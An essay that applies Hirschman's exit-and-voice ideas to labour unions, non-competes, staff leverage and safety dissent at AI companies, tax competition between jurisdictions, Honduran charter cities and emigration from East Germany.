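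Freeman tested whether unions attract people who would have stayed in their jobs anyway. He used a statistical method that in effect compares the same person's behavior with and without a union, and concluded that most of the difference came from unions changing what workers did.

It is harder to show that unions reduce quitting through voice. Union contracts usually reward seniority with longer vacations, better pensions and protection from layoffs, and workers lose much of this when they move. In Gehlbach's terms, this loss is an exit tax, and it would reduce quitting even if nobody ever filed a complaint. Union members in the early studies also reported less satisfaction with their jobs than other workers. Freeman and Medoff argued that unions encourage workers to express discontent, and that those who would otherwise have quit are still there to be surveyed. The finding could equally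 mean that unhappy workers stay to keep benefits they would lose by leaving.

Employees who complain may also suffer for it. In the 1980s, David Lewin and Richard Peterson followed American workers who had used a grievance procedure. These workers later received worse performance ratings and fewer promotions than workers who had not filed complaints, and more of them left. Some may have been weaker employees to begin with, but managers also seem to have punished workers for complaining.

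Recent studies have better isolated the effect of voice, but their results conflict. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham ran an experiment in Indian garment factories just after workers had received a disappointing pay rise. They invited randomly chosen workers to give anonymous feedback on their jobs and supervisors. These workers were less likely to quit or miss work in the following months, especially if the pay rise had badly disappointed them. The survey gave them no bargaining power or seniority benefits, so the chance to speak seems to have mattered in itself. This supports Hirschman's theory, though the workers may have benefited less, since they stayed without getting more pay.

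Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer studied a stronger form of voice in *Voice at Work* (2021). In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees the right to be represented on boards or advisory councils. The economists compared these firms with smaller ones and found no effect on how many people quit. Productivity rose slightly, apparently because managers and workers shared more information. Finnish workers already had strong unions, so another channel may have added little. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that representation will keep workers from leaving.

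Only about 6 percent of American private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, down from about 17 percent in 1983.

### Contracts that make leaving and speaking costly

Employers can also use contracts to make leaving less attractive to workers. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to work for a rival for some time after leaving. In a 2014 survey, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that about 18 percent of American workers had one, including many in low-paid jobs with no secrets to protect.

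Oregon banned most non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Starr found that the ban raised hourly wages by 2 to 3 percent on average and led more people to change jobs. Only a minority of those workers had signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was probably larger. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

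Freedom to quit helps workers less if every employer behaves the same way. Capasso (2025) makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* about employers that use software to hire workers, assign them work and rate them. A driver who dislikes being nudged to work longer hours can leave one platform, but the next may use similar methods. Hirschman's three carmakers similarly trade unhappy customers without any of them improving. Capasso adds that some job applicants change foreign-sounding names to get past screening software, so the employer never hears an objection. She concludes that exit and voice are not enough unless workers also have a say in how employers design and run these systems.

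A non-disparagement agreement can discourage employees from criticizing a company even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promise.

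Such agreements let employees leave but stop them from explaining why, so colleagues and the public have to guess. They would have been especially effective at OpenAI because much of the staff's pay came in shares.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

Six months before that report, OpenAI's employees had shown their leverage. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

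The employees had no formal say in the matter, but a research company is worth little without its researchers, and they could easily leave. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and California courts generally refuse to enforce non-competes. Microsoft's offer also solved the problem Cumming saw among journal editors, who each hesitate to leave alone. The threat to leave worked before anyone had to carry it out, as the models predict.

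The case is less encouraging for anyone who hopes employees will make AI companies safer. OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit board control so it could put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff used their leverage to defeat the board. The employees may have been right about Altman, since the board explained itself poorly. But they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and a collapse would have ended the sale.

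Employees have found it easy to use the same leverage to get higher pay. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers with very large offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, promptly told the remaining staff that the company was revising their pay. A rival's offer makes the threat to leave credible, and the employer can respond by paying more. Demands for slower development are harder to satisfy, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

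### What staff achieved in 2025 and 2026

This may be why AI company employees increasingly spoke to governments and the public as well as to their managers. In July 2026 about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter to the US government (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). They wanted it to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Government rules would bind every company, so no company would have to fear falling behind by slowing down. But employees who sign a letter and go back to work haven't threatened to withhold anything from their employer.

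Other employees have quit publicly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described a week in February when safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traced a surge of public attention to his post and to the calls for a slowdown that the heads of AI companies made in the following days.

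Two things probably helped Coxon's resignation have more effect than earlier ones. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. The company therefore could not treat it as one unhappy person's opinion. The timing was also good, because a day earlier *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Coxon can't have caused Pachocki's call, so it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to him.

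Each such resignation also takes a critic out of the company. Hirschman's demanding parents were the first to leave the school, and safety researchers who resign in protest are probably the ones who complained most. Anthropic itself was founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, partly over how it approached safety. After leaving, they no longer had a say in OpenAI's internal debates.

Employees who stay and speak up also face risks. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported that they warned the firings could have a chilling effect on colleagues. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and argued that their contacts with outside safety groups had been part of their jobs.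 Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had already asked the company to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

This is the employees' side of a disputed case, but their argument about fear doesn't depend on every detail. If staff can't tell which contacts with outsiders are allowed, careful people will avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside groups. They also asked it to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. They mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so open disagreement was not rare at the company before the firings.

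Whistleblower laws protect only some employee criticism. Since January 2026, California has forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to outside researchers or journalists, and much of the dispute at OpenAI arose from such conversations. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast, but can't point to a specific danger or a broken rule, may not be protected either.

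Safety work at OpenAI appears to have grown, though staff pressure is only one possible reason. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, to researchers moving into safety work, and to the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

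### If AI does the research

This leverage depends on AI companies needing their researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much of the company's research its coding agents could do. According to EconoTimes, in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents.

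The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On these figures, an engineer who writes that code has more leverage than a colleague who monitors training. The people who watch training runs may also be among the first to see something worrying, so the company could lose a source of warnings if it replaced them.

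The median researcher in the survey said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, and only 101 people answered the survey, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The answer means that a typical researcher thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them. It doesn't mean that 40 percent of the staff are unnecessary, since the company would presumably still rather have 100 people with agents.

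Good judgment about what to try next may protect researchers for longer. The people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and said humans had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

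Employees can lose leverage before a company is able to replace all of them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and needs 700 of them to keep its main project going. A walkout by 301 people would stop it. If AI agents then allow 300 people to run the project, more than 700 would have to walk out together. A nearly unanimous revolt like the one in 2023 would still succeed, but a worried minority could no longer stop the project. The lab would also need to keep only 300 people, and it could afford to pay each of them a great deal to stay.

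## Does competition between jurisdictions make governments better?

Someone who can't easily leave the country can often move to another town or state, and investors can send money almost anywhere. Governments therefore compete for residents, firms and capital, which economists call jurisdictional competition. The evidence suggests that this competition affects whom governments serve more than how well they run things, though there are several theories of how it could make governments better.

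### Sorting residents

The best-known theory comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal how much they value public services when they choose where to live. Economists at the time doubted that any market could reveal this, since everyone has reason to understate their interest and let others pay. But a family that moves to a town with high taxes and good schools shows that it wants that combination. Later writers called this kind of choice foot voting.

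Suppose two towns have 100 households each. In both, half the households would pay up to $500 a year for a swimming pool and the other half only $100. A pool costs each household in the town $300 a year. If both towns build one, the swimmers gain $200 each and the others lose $200 each, so there is no overall gain. If all the swimmers move to one town, the others move to the second, and only the swimmers' town builds a pool, 100 households gain $200 each and nobody loses.

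The whole gain in this example came from people moving to towns whose services suited them better. The mayors governed no better than before, so foot voting can make people better off without improving a badly run town.

Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so they don't need to be near a job, and that one town's services don't affect other towns. Each town in his model has a size at which it can provide its services most cheaply. Towns below that size try to attract residents, but governments hardly compete in any other way.

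Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, objected that people's ability to vote with their feet depends on their income and wealth, and that racial discrimination made this ability even more unequal in the United States. He blamed this inequality for the partial ruin of the country's big cities.

Homeowners also can't fully escape a bad local government by moving. In 1969 the economist Wallace Oates compared 53 towns in New Jersey and found that houses cost more where schools spent more, and less where property taxes were higher. Buyers evidently noticed what towns offered, as Tiebout's theory requires. But if mismanagement takes $40,000 off the value of a house, an owner who sells bears that loss, which gives owners who stay a financial reason to go to council meetings.

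In 2000, Caroline Hoxby tested whether a choice of districts makes schools better. She compared American metropolitan areas with many school districts to those with few. Because school quality might have affected how many districts survived, she used only the differences that came from streams, since areas with more streams had originally been divided into more districts. She found that pupils scored higher and schools spent less where families had more choice. Jesse Rothstein reanalyzed the data in 2007 and found that the result depended heavily on how she had counted the streams. Hoxby defended her count, and the dispute left the best-known test of the theory inconclusive.

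Relatively few Americans move to another state in any one year. According to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?*, 7.16 million people, or 2.1 percent of those aged one or older, did so in 2024. Much of this movement cancels out. For example, about 77,200 people moved from California to Texas, while 45,400 moved the other way. Most movers give housing, family or work as their reason, so a governor can't assume that people left because of state policy.

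Interstate moves became rarer in every age group between 1996 and 2024, according to the Richmond Fed's *Why Is Geographic Mobility Declining?* One explanation is that women's earnings opportunities have improved, which makes moving costlier for couples. But Americans may be as able to leave as they ever were. Tesar and Watson (2025), in *Do American workers still move to find work*, report that workers' tendency to move in response to job gains and losses has stayed fairly constant since the 1950s.

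### Restraining a government that wants revenue

Some eighteenth-century writers hoped that movable wealth would restrain kings. Hirschman recounts that Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad without a trace, because rulers could no longer seize that wealth at will and had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that an owner of capital, unlike a landowner, can move it to another country to avoid a burdensome tax.

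Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan turned this into a theory of government in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that governments want as much revenue as they can get and that elections restrain them only weakly. In their theory, people's ability to move limits taxes in a way that voting can't, because a government that taxes too heavily loses taxpayers.

A simple formula shows how the limit works. Suppose that at a tax rate of t, the amount left to tax is proportional to (1 − t)^ε, where ε measures how readily people or capital leave. Revenue is then proportional to t(1 − t)^ε, which is highest at:

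t = 1/(1 + ε)

A greedy government will charge 80 percent if ε is 0.25, 50 percent if ε is 1, and 20 percent if ε is 4. The formula also predicts that the government will charge lower rates to groups that can leave more easily.

Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted small jurisdictions to raise their own taxes. They opposed having a central government collect the money and share it out, an arrangement they saw as a cartel of governments. They predicted that the public sector would be smaller where taxing and spending were more decentralized. Oates looked for this pattern in 1985 among 43 countries and among 48 American states, and found it in neither group. Some later studies have found it and others have not.

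Even a clear finding that competition shrinks governments wouldn't show that it improves them. Citizens gain from a smaller budget if their government would have wasted the money, but lose if it would have spent the money on clinics they wanted.

### Which federations can benefit

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, started from an old dilemma. A government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. He thought a federation could solve this under conditions he called market-preserving federalism:

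- Each level of government has a defined area of authority, and local governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
- The local governments share a common market, so none of them can keep out goods or people from the others.
- They face a hard budget constraint, which means that they can't print money or count on a bailout.
- The central government can't take back their powers whenever it likes.

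A town can protect inefficient local firms if it can shut out competitors' goods. If its officials expect a bailout, they have as little reason to worry about residents and businesses leaving as the managers of the Nigerian railway had to worry about losing customers.

Weingast's examples included eighteenth-century England, where manufacturers escaped guild rules by setting up in places that didn't enforce them. He also included China after the reforms of the late 1970s, when local governments competed for investment. China is a difficult example for the last condition, because no constitution or court could stop Beijing from reclaiming powers it had given away. In 1994 it took back a large share of tax revenue, yet the economy still grew fast.

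### When weak jurisdictions give up

Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman argued in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (2005) that these theories assume competing governments have roughly equal chances of attracting capital. Suppose investors can earn 8 percent in a province with a good port and 2 percent in a landlocked one, and that better roads and honest courts would add 4 percentage points in either. If capital can't move, the landlocked government has reason to reform, since reform would raise its own investors' return to 6 percent and it could tax the gain.

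If capital can move, investors will still choose 8 percent at the port over 6 percent inland. The landlocked government would pay for the reforms and lose the investors anyway, so it may prefer to take what it can from whoever remains. The port province competes with other ports, so it has good reason to keep improving. If both provinces had started at 5 percent, each would have had to reform, because investors would have chosen 9 percent in a reformed province over 5 percent in an unreformed one.

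Cai and Treisman's result is theoretical, and it is uncertain how often real governments give up in this way. But it means capital mobility may put the least pressure on the governments that most need to improve. Hirschman worried about a similar gap between top and middling schools.

### Learning from the neighbors

Competition could also work through voters who never move. They often can't tell whether taxes rose because the governor wasted money or because costs rose everywhere, but they can compare their taxes with those in the state next door. Economists call this yardstick competition. Exit can inform voice in this way, because people who have moved can tell their old and new neighbors how other places are governed.

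Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied tax changes in American states from 1960 to 1988 in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995). Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose the next election, but less so if neighboring states had raised theirs too. States also tended to follow their neighbors' tax changes, but only when the governor could run again. The risk that firms and residents will leave is the same in a governor's final term, so this pattern suggests that the governors were worried about votes.

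Neighboring states also have similar economies, so their taxes might move together even if governments don't copy each other. Two later studies dealt with this problem better, and neither found that governments copied their neighbors. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012) used a Finnish reform that forced some municipalities to raise property taxes. Adam Isen (2014) compared places in Ohio where voters had narrowly passed a local tax with places where they had narrowly rejected one. Both studied local taxes, which get less attention than state taxes, so Besley and Case may still be right about states.

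Governments can also learn from each other's policies. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Massachusetts passed a law in 2006 requiring its residents to have health insurance, and Congress used much of the law's design for the Affordable Care Act four years later. Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to copy children's health insurance policies from states that had reduced the share of poor children without coverage.

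But politicians may experiment too little. Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that a governor whose experiment fails takes the blame, while other governors can copy a success without taking that risk. Politicians may also copy for the wrong reasons. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim studied more than 700 state policies and found that since about 2000, states had mainly copied others with the same political leaning.

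Where a government runs a trial also affects what others can learn from it. Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected more than 600 policy experiments by the Chinese government and found that over 80 percent took place in areas better off than average. Local officials also put in extra effort during the trials. A policy could therefore look good in a trial and then disappoint in the rest of the country.

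### Do high taxes drive people away?

Famous people sometimes move for tax reasons, as the Rolling Stones did when they left England for France in the early 1970s. *Taxation and Migration*, a review by Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), cites this example and finds that high earners, and people whose skills are useful anywhere, can respond strongly to taxes. From 1991 Denmark offered highly paid foreigners a low flat tax for up to three years. Their number roughly doubled relative to the number of foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify.

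Taxes seem to affect where natives live much less than where foreigners live. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva estimated in 2016 that if a country let top inventors keep 1 percent more of their income, it would have about 1 percent more foreign ones but only 0.03 percent more of its own. *Do European top earners react to labour taxation through migration* notes that earlier studies covered a few specific occupations, which may not represent top earners as a whole.

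Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016), in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, used tax records for every American who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. In a typical year 2.4 percent of them moved to another state, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population and about 4.5 percent of the poorest. High earners tend to have spouses, children in school and business contacts where they live. The researchers found some movement toward lower-tax states, but it was small and mostly due to Florida.

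Even if high earners respond fairly strongly to a tax increase, a state may lose little revenue from their leaving. Suppose 1,000 people earn $2 million each, and the state raises their tax from 5 to 6 percent. They now keep 94 percent of their income instead of 95, a fall of about 1 percent. If 1 percent of them leave as a result, revenue still rises from $100 million to almost $119 million, compared with $120 million if nobody had left.

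States with higher tax rates have more revenue to lose, and taxpayers can reduce what they owe without moving. In 2012 California raised its top income tax rate by 3 percentage points, to 13.3 percent. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu (2024) found that departures increased slightly and those who stayed reported less income. These responses cancelled about 45 percent of the extra revenue in the first year and 61 percent within two years.

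The very richest may be more mobile. After a 2001 change in federal law, state estate taxes began to depend on where a rich person lived. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) tracked the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. By 2010, about 21 percent of those who had lived in states with an estate tax had moved to a state without one, while only about 1 percent had moved the other way. Moretti and Wilson still calculated that most states would gain more from the tax than they would lose.

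Recent evidence mostly fits this. In 2025 France's Council of Economic Analysis found that higher taxes on capital had led more of the wealthy to leave, but too few to affect the economy much. Massachusetts, which has charged an extra 4 percent on incomes over $1 million since 2023, collected about $3 billion from it in fiscal 2025, well above forecasts. Rising stock prices surely helped, so the revenue doesn't prove that nobody left.

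Kleven and colleagues warned against treating any of these estimates as fixed, because how readily people move depends on the jurisdiction's size, its other policies and whether governments coordinate their taxes. They also cautioned against relying too heavily on evidence of mobility to argue for less redistribution.

### The race to the bottom

Critics of tax competition fear that governments will undercut each other until none can pay for what its people want. Suppose two states have 50 factories each, and every factory pays $1 million a year in tax. One state cuts the tax to $800,000 and attracts 20 factories from the other. It now collects $56 million a year, and the other state collects $30 million. When the second state matches the cut, the factories return, and each state collects $40 million instead of the original $50 million.

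Brennan and Buchanan would welcome this result, because they expected governments to waste the $10 million. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab argued in 1988 that firms also want roads, courts and educated workers, so a government that cuts taxes by cutting services may lose firms. In their model, competition between similar communities leads to good policies, provided that local governments serve their residents and can tax them directly for what they use. Competition no longer leads to good policies where governments have to tax capital to pay for schools.

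The critics seem to be right about corporate tax rates. The average rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in 2024, according to the Tax Foundation. But rich countries collect at least as much corporate tax as a share of GDP as they did in 1980, partly because they closed loopholes and more businesses incorporated.

Environmental rules fit the theory less well. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave American states more control over environmental policy, and John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) found no sign of a race to the bottom afterward. A large market can also raise standards. Carmakers met California's strict emission rules because they wanted to sell cars there. A firm can move its factory more easily than it can give up 39 million potential customers, so a state has more leverage over firms that need to sell there.

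Governments can also agree to stop undercutting each other. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies. Supporters saw the agreement as an end to the race to the bottom, while anyone who shares Brennan and Buchanan's view would see it as a cartel. It has been hard to maintain, and in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

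### Why capital gains more than workers

Hirschman was much less hopeful about movable wealth than Montesquieu. By 1978, he wrote, the rich often moved their money abroad when a government tried to tax their privileges or share the gains from growth more widely. This kind of exit, which had once restrained arbitrary kings, could now block reforms. He thought this mattered most in small and poor countries. In the largest countries, owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to influence public opinion instead.

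Sweden offers a rough test of Clark and colleagues' idea that the Wallenbergs could stay quiet because they could leave. Sweden removed its last important controls on moving money abroad in 1989. In 1991 it began taxing income from capital at a flat 30 percent, while the top rate on wages was about 50 percent. In 1997 it exempted the largest owners of listed companies from its wealth tax, while smaller savers kept paying it. It abolished the inheritance tax at the end of 2004 and the wealth tax in 2007. The order of events fits the idea, but the old taxes had many loopholes and many economists wanted them abolished anyway.

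In rich countries, Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker (2019) found that globalization raised taxes on middle-class workers after 1994 and lowered them for the top 1 percent. In poorer countries, by contrast, Pierre Bachas and colleagues found that taxes on capital have risen since the 1990s, in part because trade moved business into large companies, which are easier to tax than street traders and may remain so even when they can move their capital abroad.

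Mobile firms can also ask governments to pay them to come. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) studied the large individual deals that American states and cities offer to companies, and found that the average deal was worth $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs. A bakery that has been in town for forty years gets no such offer, and neither do its employees, because nobody expects them to leave.

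In November 2026 California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Voters also passed Proposition 42, a countermeasure that billionaires had put on the ballot, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The measure bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo it.

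These billionaires were much louder than the Wallenbergs. Governor Gavin Newsom had opposed the tax early on, as Clark and colleagues would expect of a leader whose budget depends on the rich. But the union had bypassed him by going to the voters, so the billionaires had to persuade them too. The tax applied to anyone who had lived in California on January 1, 2026, so they couldn't use exit to avoid it after the vote and turned to voice, much as Hirschman predicted for large countries.

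The threat of exit still played a part in the campaign. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) describes opponents' warnings that billionaires would leave and take their future income tax with them. Nobody can separate this argument's effect on the vote from that of the money spent spreading it. In the same election, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted an 8.4 percent rate on such incomes. Campaign spending was far lower in both states than in California. Both taxes fall on income rather than wealth, so the comparison is imperfect, but the fear that rich people will leave doesn't defeat every tax on them.

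### Building new places to go

If existing governments are slow to improve, people might create new ones to move to. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, in which a country sets aside empty land, gives it new rules and lets in anyone who prefers them. Honduras was the first to try. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the project, recounts that the Supreme Court struck down the first law in October 2012 and that Congress removed four of the judges that December. Lawmakers approved a similar scheme in 2013. Próspera, a privately run zone on the island of Roatán, opened under that scheme with money from Silicon Valley investors.

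Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to end the zones. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that it had been unconstitutional from the start. The zones "remain legally void", according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). Próspera was still operating in June 2026 and had a $10.7 billion international arbitration claim against Honduras, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the country's annual output.

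In September the attorney general filed a criminal complaint against two people connected with the zone, accusing them of treason and usurping public office (Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). No court has ruled on the accusations. Próspera replied by proposing talks with the government, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

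A charter city needs the last of Weingast's conditions more than an ordinary town does, because people will only build there if the host country can't revoke its special status. Honduras's constitution didn't provide that assurance, so Próspera's investors are relying on arbitration, which could make closing the zone very expensive. This gives the investors leverage over Honduras, but it does little for a resident who is unhappy with how Próspera is run. Hondurans who voted to end the zones may also have to help compensate the investors.

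## Does emigration push governments to reform?

Emigrants, unlike people who move within a country, leave their national government. In 1778 the French economist Turgot wrote in a letter that European governments would have to become just and enlightened, because oppressed people could now escape to America. Hirschman quoted the letter in his 1978 essay on exit and the state, and noted that Turgot was treating a state like a firm that improves because its customers leave. In practice, governments have reacted to emigration in different ways, and many have welcomed it.

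### Emigration as a safety valve

Rulers in Turgot's time mostly counted people as wealth and tried to keep them. Britain, for example, barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824. Most European governments stopped trying to prevent emigration during the nineteenth century. Populations were growing fast, and industry found enough workers even as tens of millions of people left for the Americas.

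Many of the emigrants were also people whom a government could happily do without. Hirschman thought the ships carried many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. He cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found fewer socialist votes where more people emigrated. This is only a correlation, and smallholders and landless laborers tended to live in different parts of the country, which could explain both the voting and the emigration.

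Many of the countries that were losing people also extended the vote in the same decades. Hirschman suggested that the two might be connected, because letting more people vote was less risky for rulers once many of the angriest had left. If so, emigration made reform safer for rulers without forcing it on them. He had looked for historians who had considered the idea and found none, so it remained a conjecture.

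Rulers can expel their opponents instead of waiting for them to leave. The Soviet Union expelled the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in 1974. Two years later East Germany let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann perform in Cologne and then refused to let him back in. Exiling him spared the government a political trial, but many East German writers and artists signed a protest, and several of the best known later left.

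Emigration stops being convenient for a government when too many people leave. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year, mostly to Britain. People who had once called emigration a safety valve began to say that the country was bleeding to death. In 1958 the political parties accepted, without opposition, a national plan to develop the economy and attract foreign capital. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman pointed out that Britain's economic troubles may have been partly responsible. Ireland came close to what Turgot had hoped for. East Germany, which was also losing many residents around that time, built a wall to keep them from leaving.

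Hirschman thought emigration threatened small countries most, because a large neighbor can easily absorb people whose loss would cripple a small one. Small countries could try to keep people by offering things that emigrants can't take with them, such as peace, equality, civil liberties or even the pleasure of understanding their own country's oddities. He admitted that this solution was perhaps "too beautiful to be real", since a few rich countries tend to do well on most of these counts at once.

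### East Germany before 1989

East Germany was founded in 1949 and by 1961 had lost 2.7 million people, about 15 percent of its original population. Many were young and well educated. The government closed the border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still travel to East Berlin and cross into West Berlin.

This flight did produce one attempt at reform. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed by how many people were leaving, made the East German government announce a softer course. The government apologized for mistakes and offered concessions to farmers, shopkeepers and the churches, but it kept a recent increase in workers' production quotas. Workers went on strike within days, the strikes grew into an uprising, and Soviet tanks put it down. East Germans learned that protest could be deadly, and kept leaving until the government began to build the Berlin Wall in August 1961.

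After building the Berlin Wall, East Germany still let an average of 25,000 people a year emigrate legally from 1962 to 1988, and it chose them carefully. In a random sample of 540 applications from East Berlin, mostly from the 1980s, people who had openly opposed the government were about 12 percentage points more likely to get permission on their first attempt than similar people who had not. Applicants over 60, who would otherwise have drawn pensions, had a better than even chance of getting permission. Professionals were less than half as likely to get it as the unemployed. West Germany also paid East Germany to release more than 30,000 political prisoners.

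A government that lets its opponents leave gives everyone else who wants to leave a reason to become an opponent. East Germany dealt with this by punishing people who applied to leave. They could lose their jobs or go to prison, and active opponents were the most likely to be punished. Only the most determined applicants, who were also the people the government most wanted to lose, kept going.

The arrangement worked less well after 1983, when East Germany relaxed its emigration rules, partly in return for West German loans. Applications to leave rose from about 10,000 a year to almost 58,000 in 1984, and an extra 65,000 people left over two years. Officials hoped this would satisfy the demand to leave. But three years later, attempts to cross the border illegally surged in the counties that had lost the most people, and residents there sent the government more petitions about exit visas.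 They had seen their neighbors leave and learned how to do it. According to one internal report, each permitted departure usually produced one or two new applicants.

### "We want out" and "We're staying here"

Hungary began to take down the fence on its Austrian border in May 1989, and on September 11 it openly let East Germans through. According to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, just under 95,000 people had fled in the 28 years since the Wall went up. After Hungary opened its border, about 25,000 fled every month, so roughly as many people fled in four months as in the previous 28 years.

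Thousands more East Germans climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague and refused to leave until they could go west. It is hard to say whether they were leaving or protesting. Mueller argued in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that under authoritarian rule, exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people.

People in Leipzig had gathered in St. Nicholas Church on Monday evenings since the early 1980s to pray for peace. The prayers attracted many people waiting for exit visas, and in early September 1989 some of them came out of the church shouting "We want out." Others answered, "We're staying here." A West Berlin newspaper reported on September 9 that the two groups were marching separately.

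Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, collected several meanings of the second slogan, some of them from activists he met in Leipzig in 1992. It could mean that people would stay even though they didn't like it, or that they would stay in order to change things. It could also mean "you won't get rid of us", which must have been unwelcome to a government that had pushed out its critics for decades. The first slogan, "We want out", gained a second meaning in October, when demonstrators surrounded by police shouted it meaning only that they wanted to leave the street.

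On October 9 nobody in Leipzig knew whether the police would shoot. *Der Fall der DDR vor 29 Jahren* (Tallisová Dražanová) describes soldiers and heavily armed police filling the city center, and a rumor that hospitals were preparing emergency beds and blood. About 70,000 people marched anyway, and the police held back. Nine days later the party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker. By November 6 more than 300,000 people were marching in Leipzig. On November 9 the government announced freer travel so clumsily that crowds went to the Wall that night, and the guards let them through.

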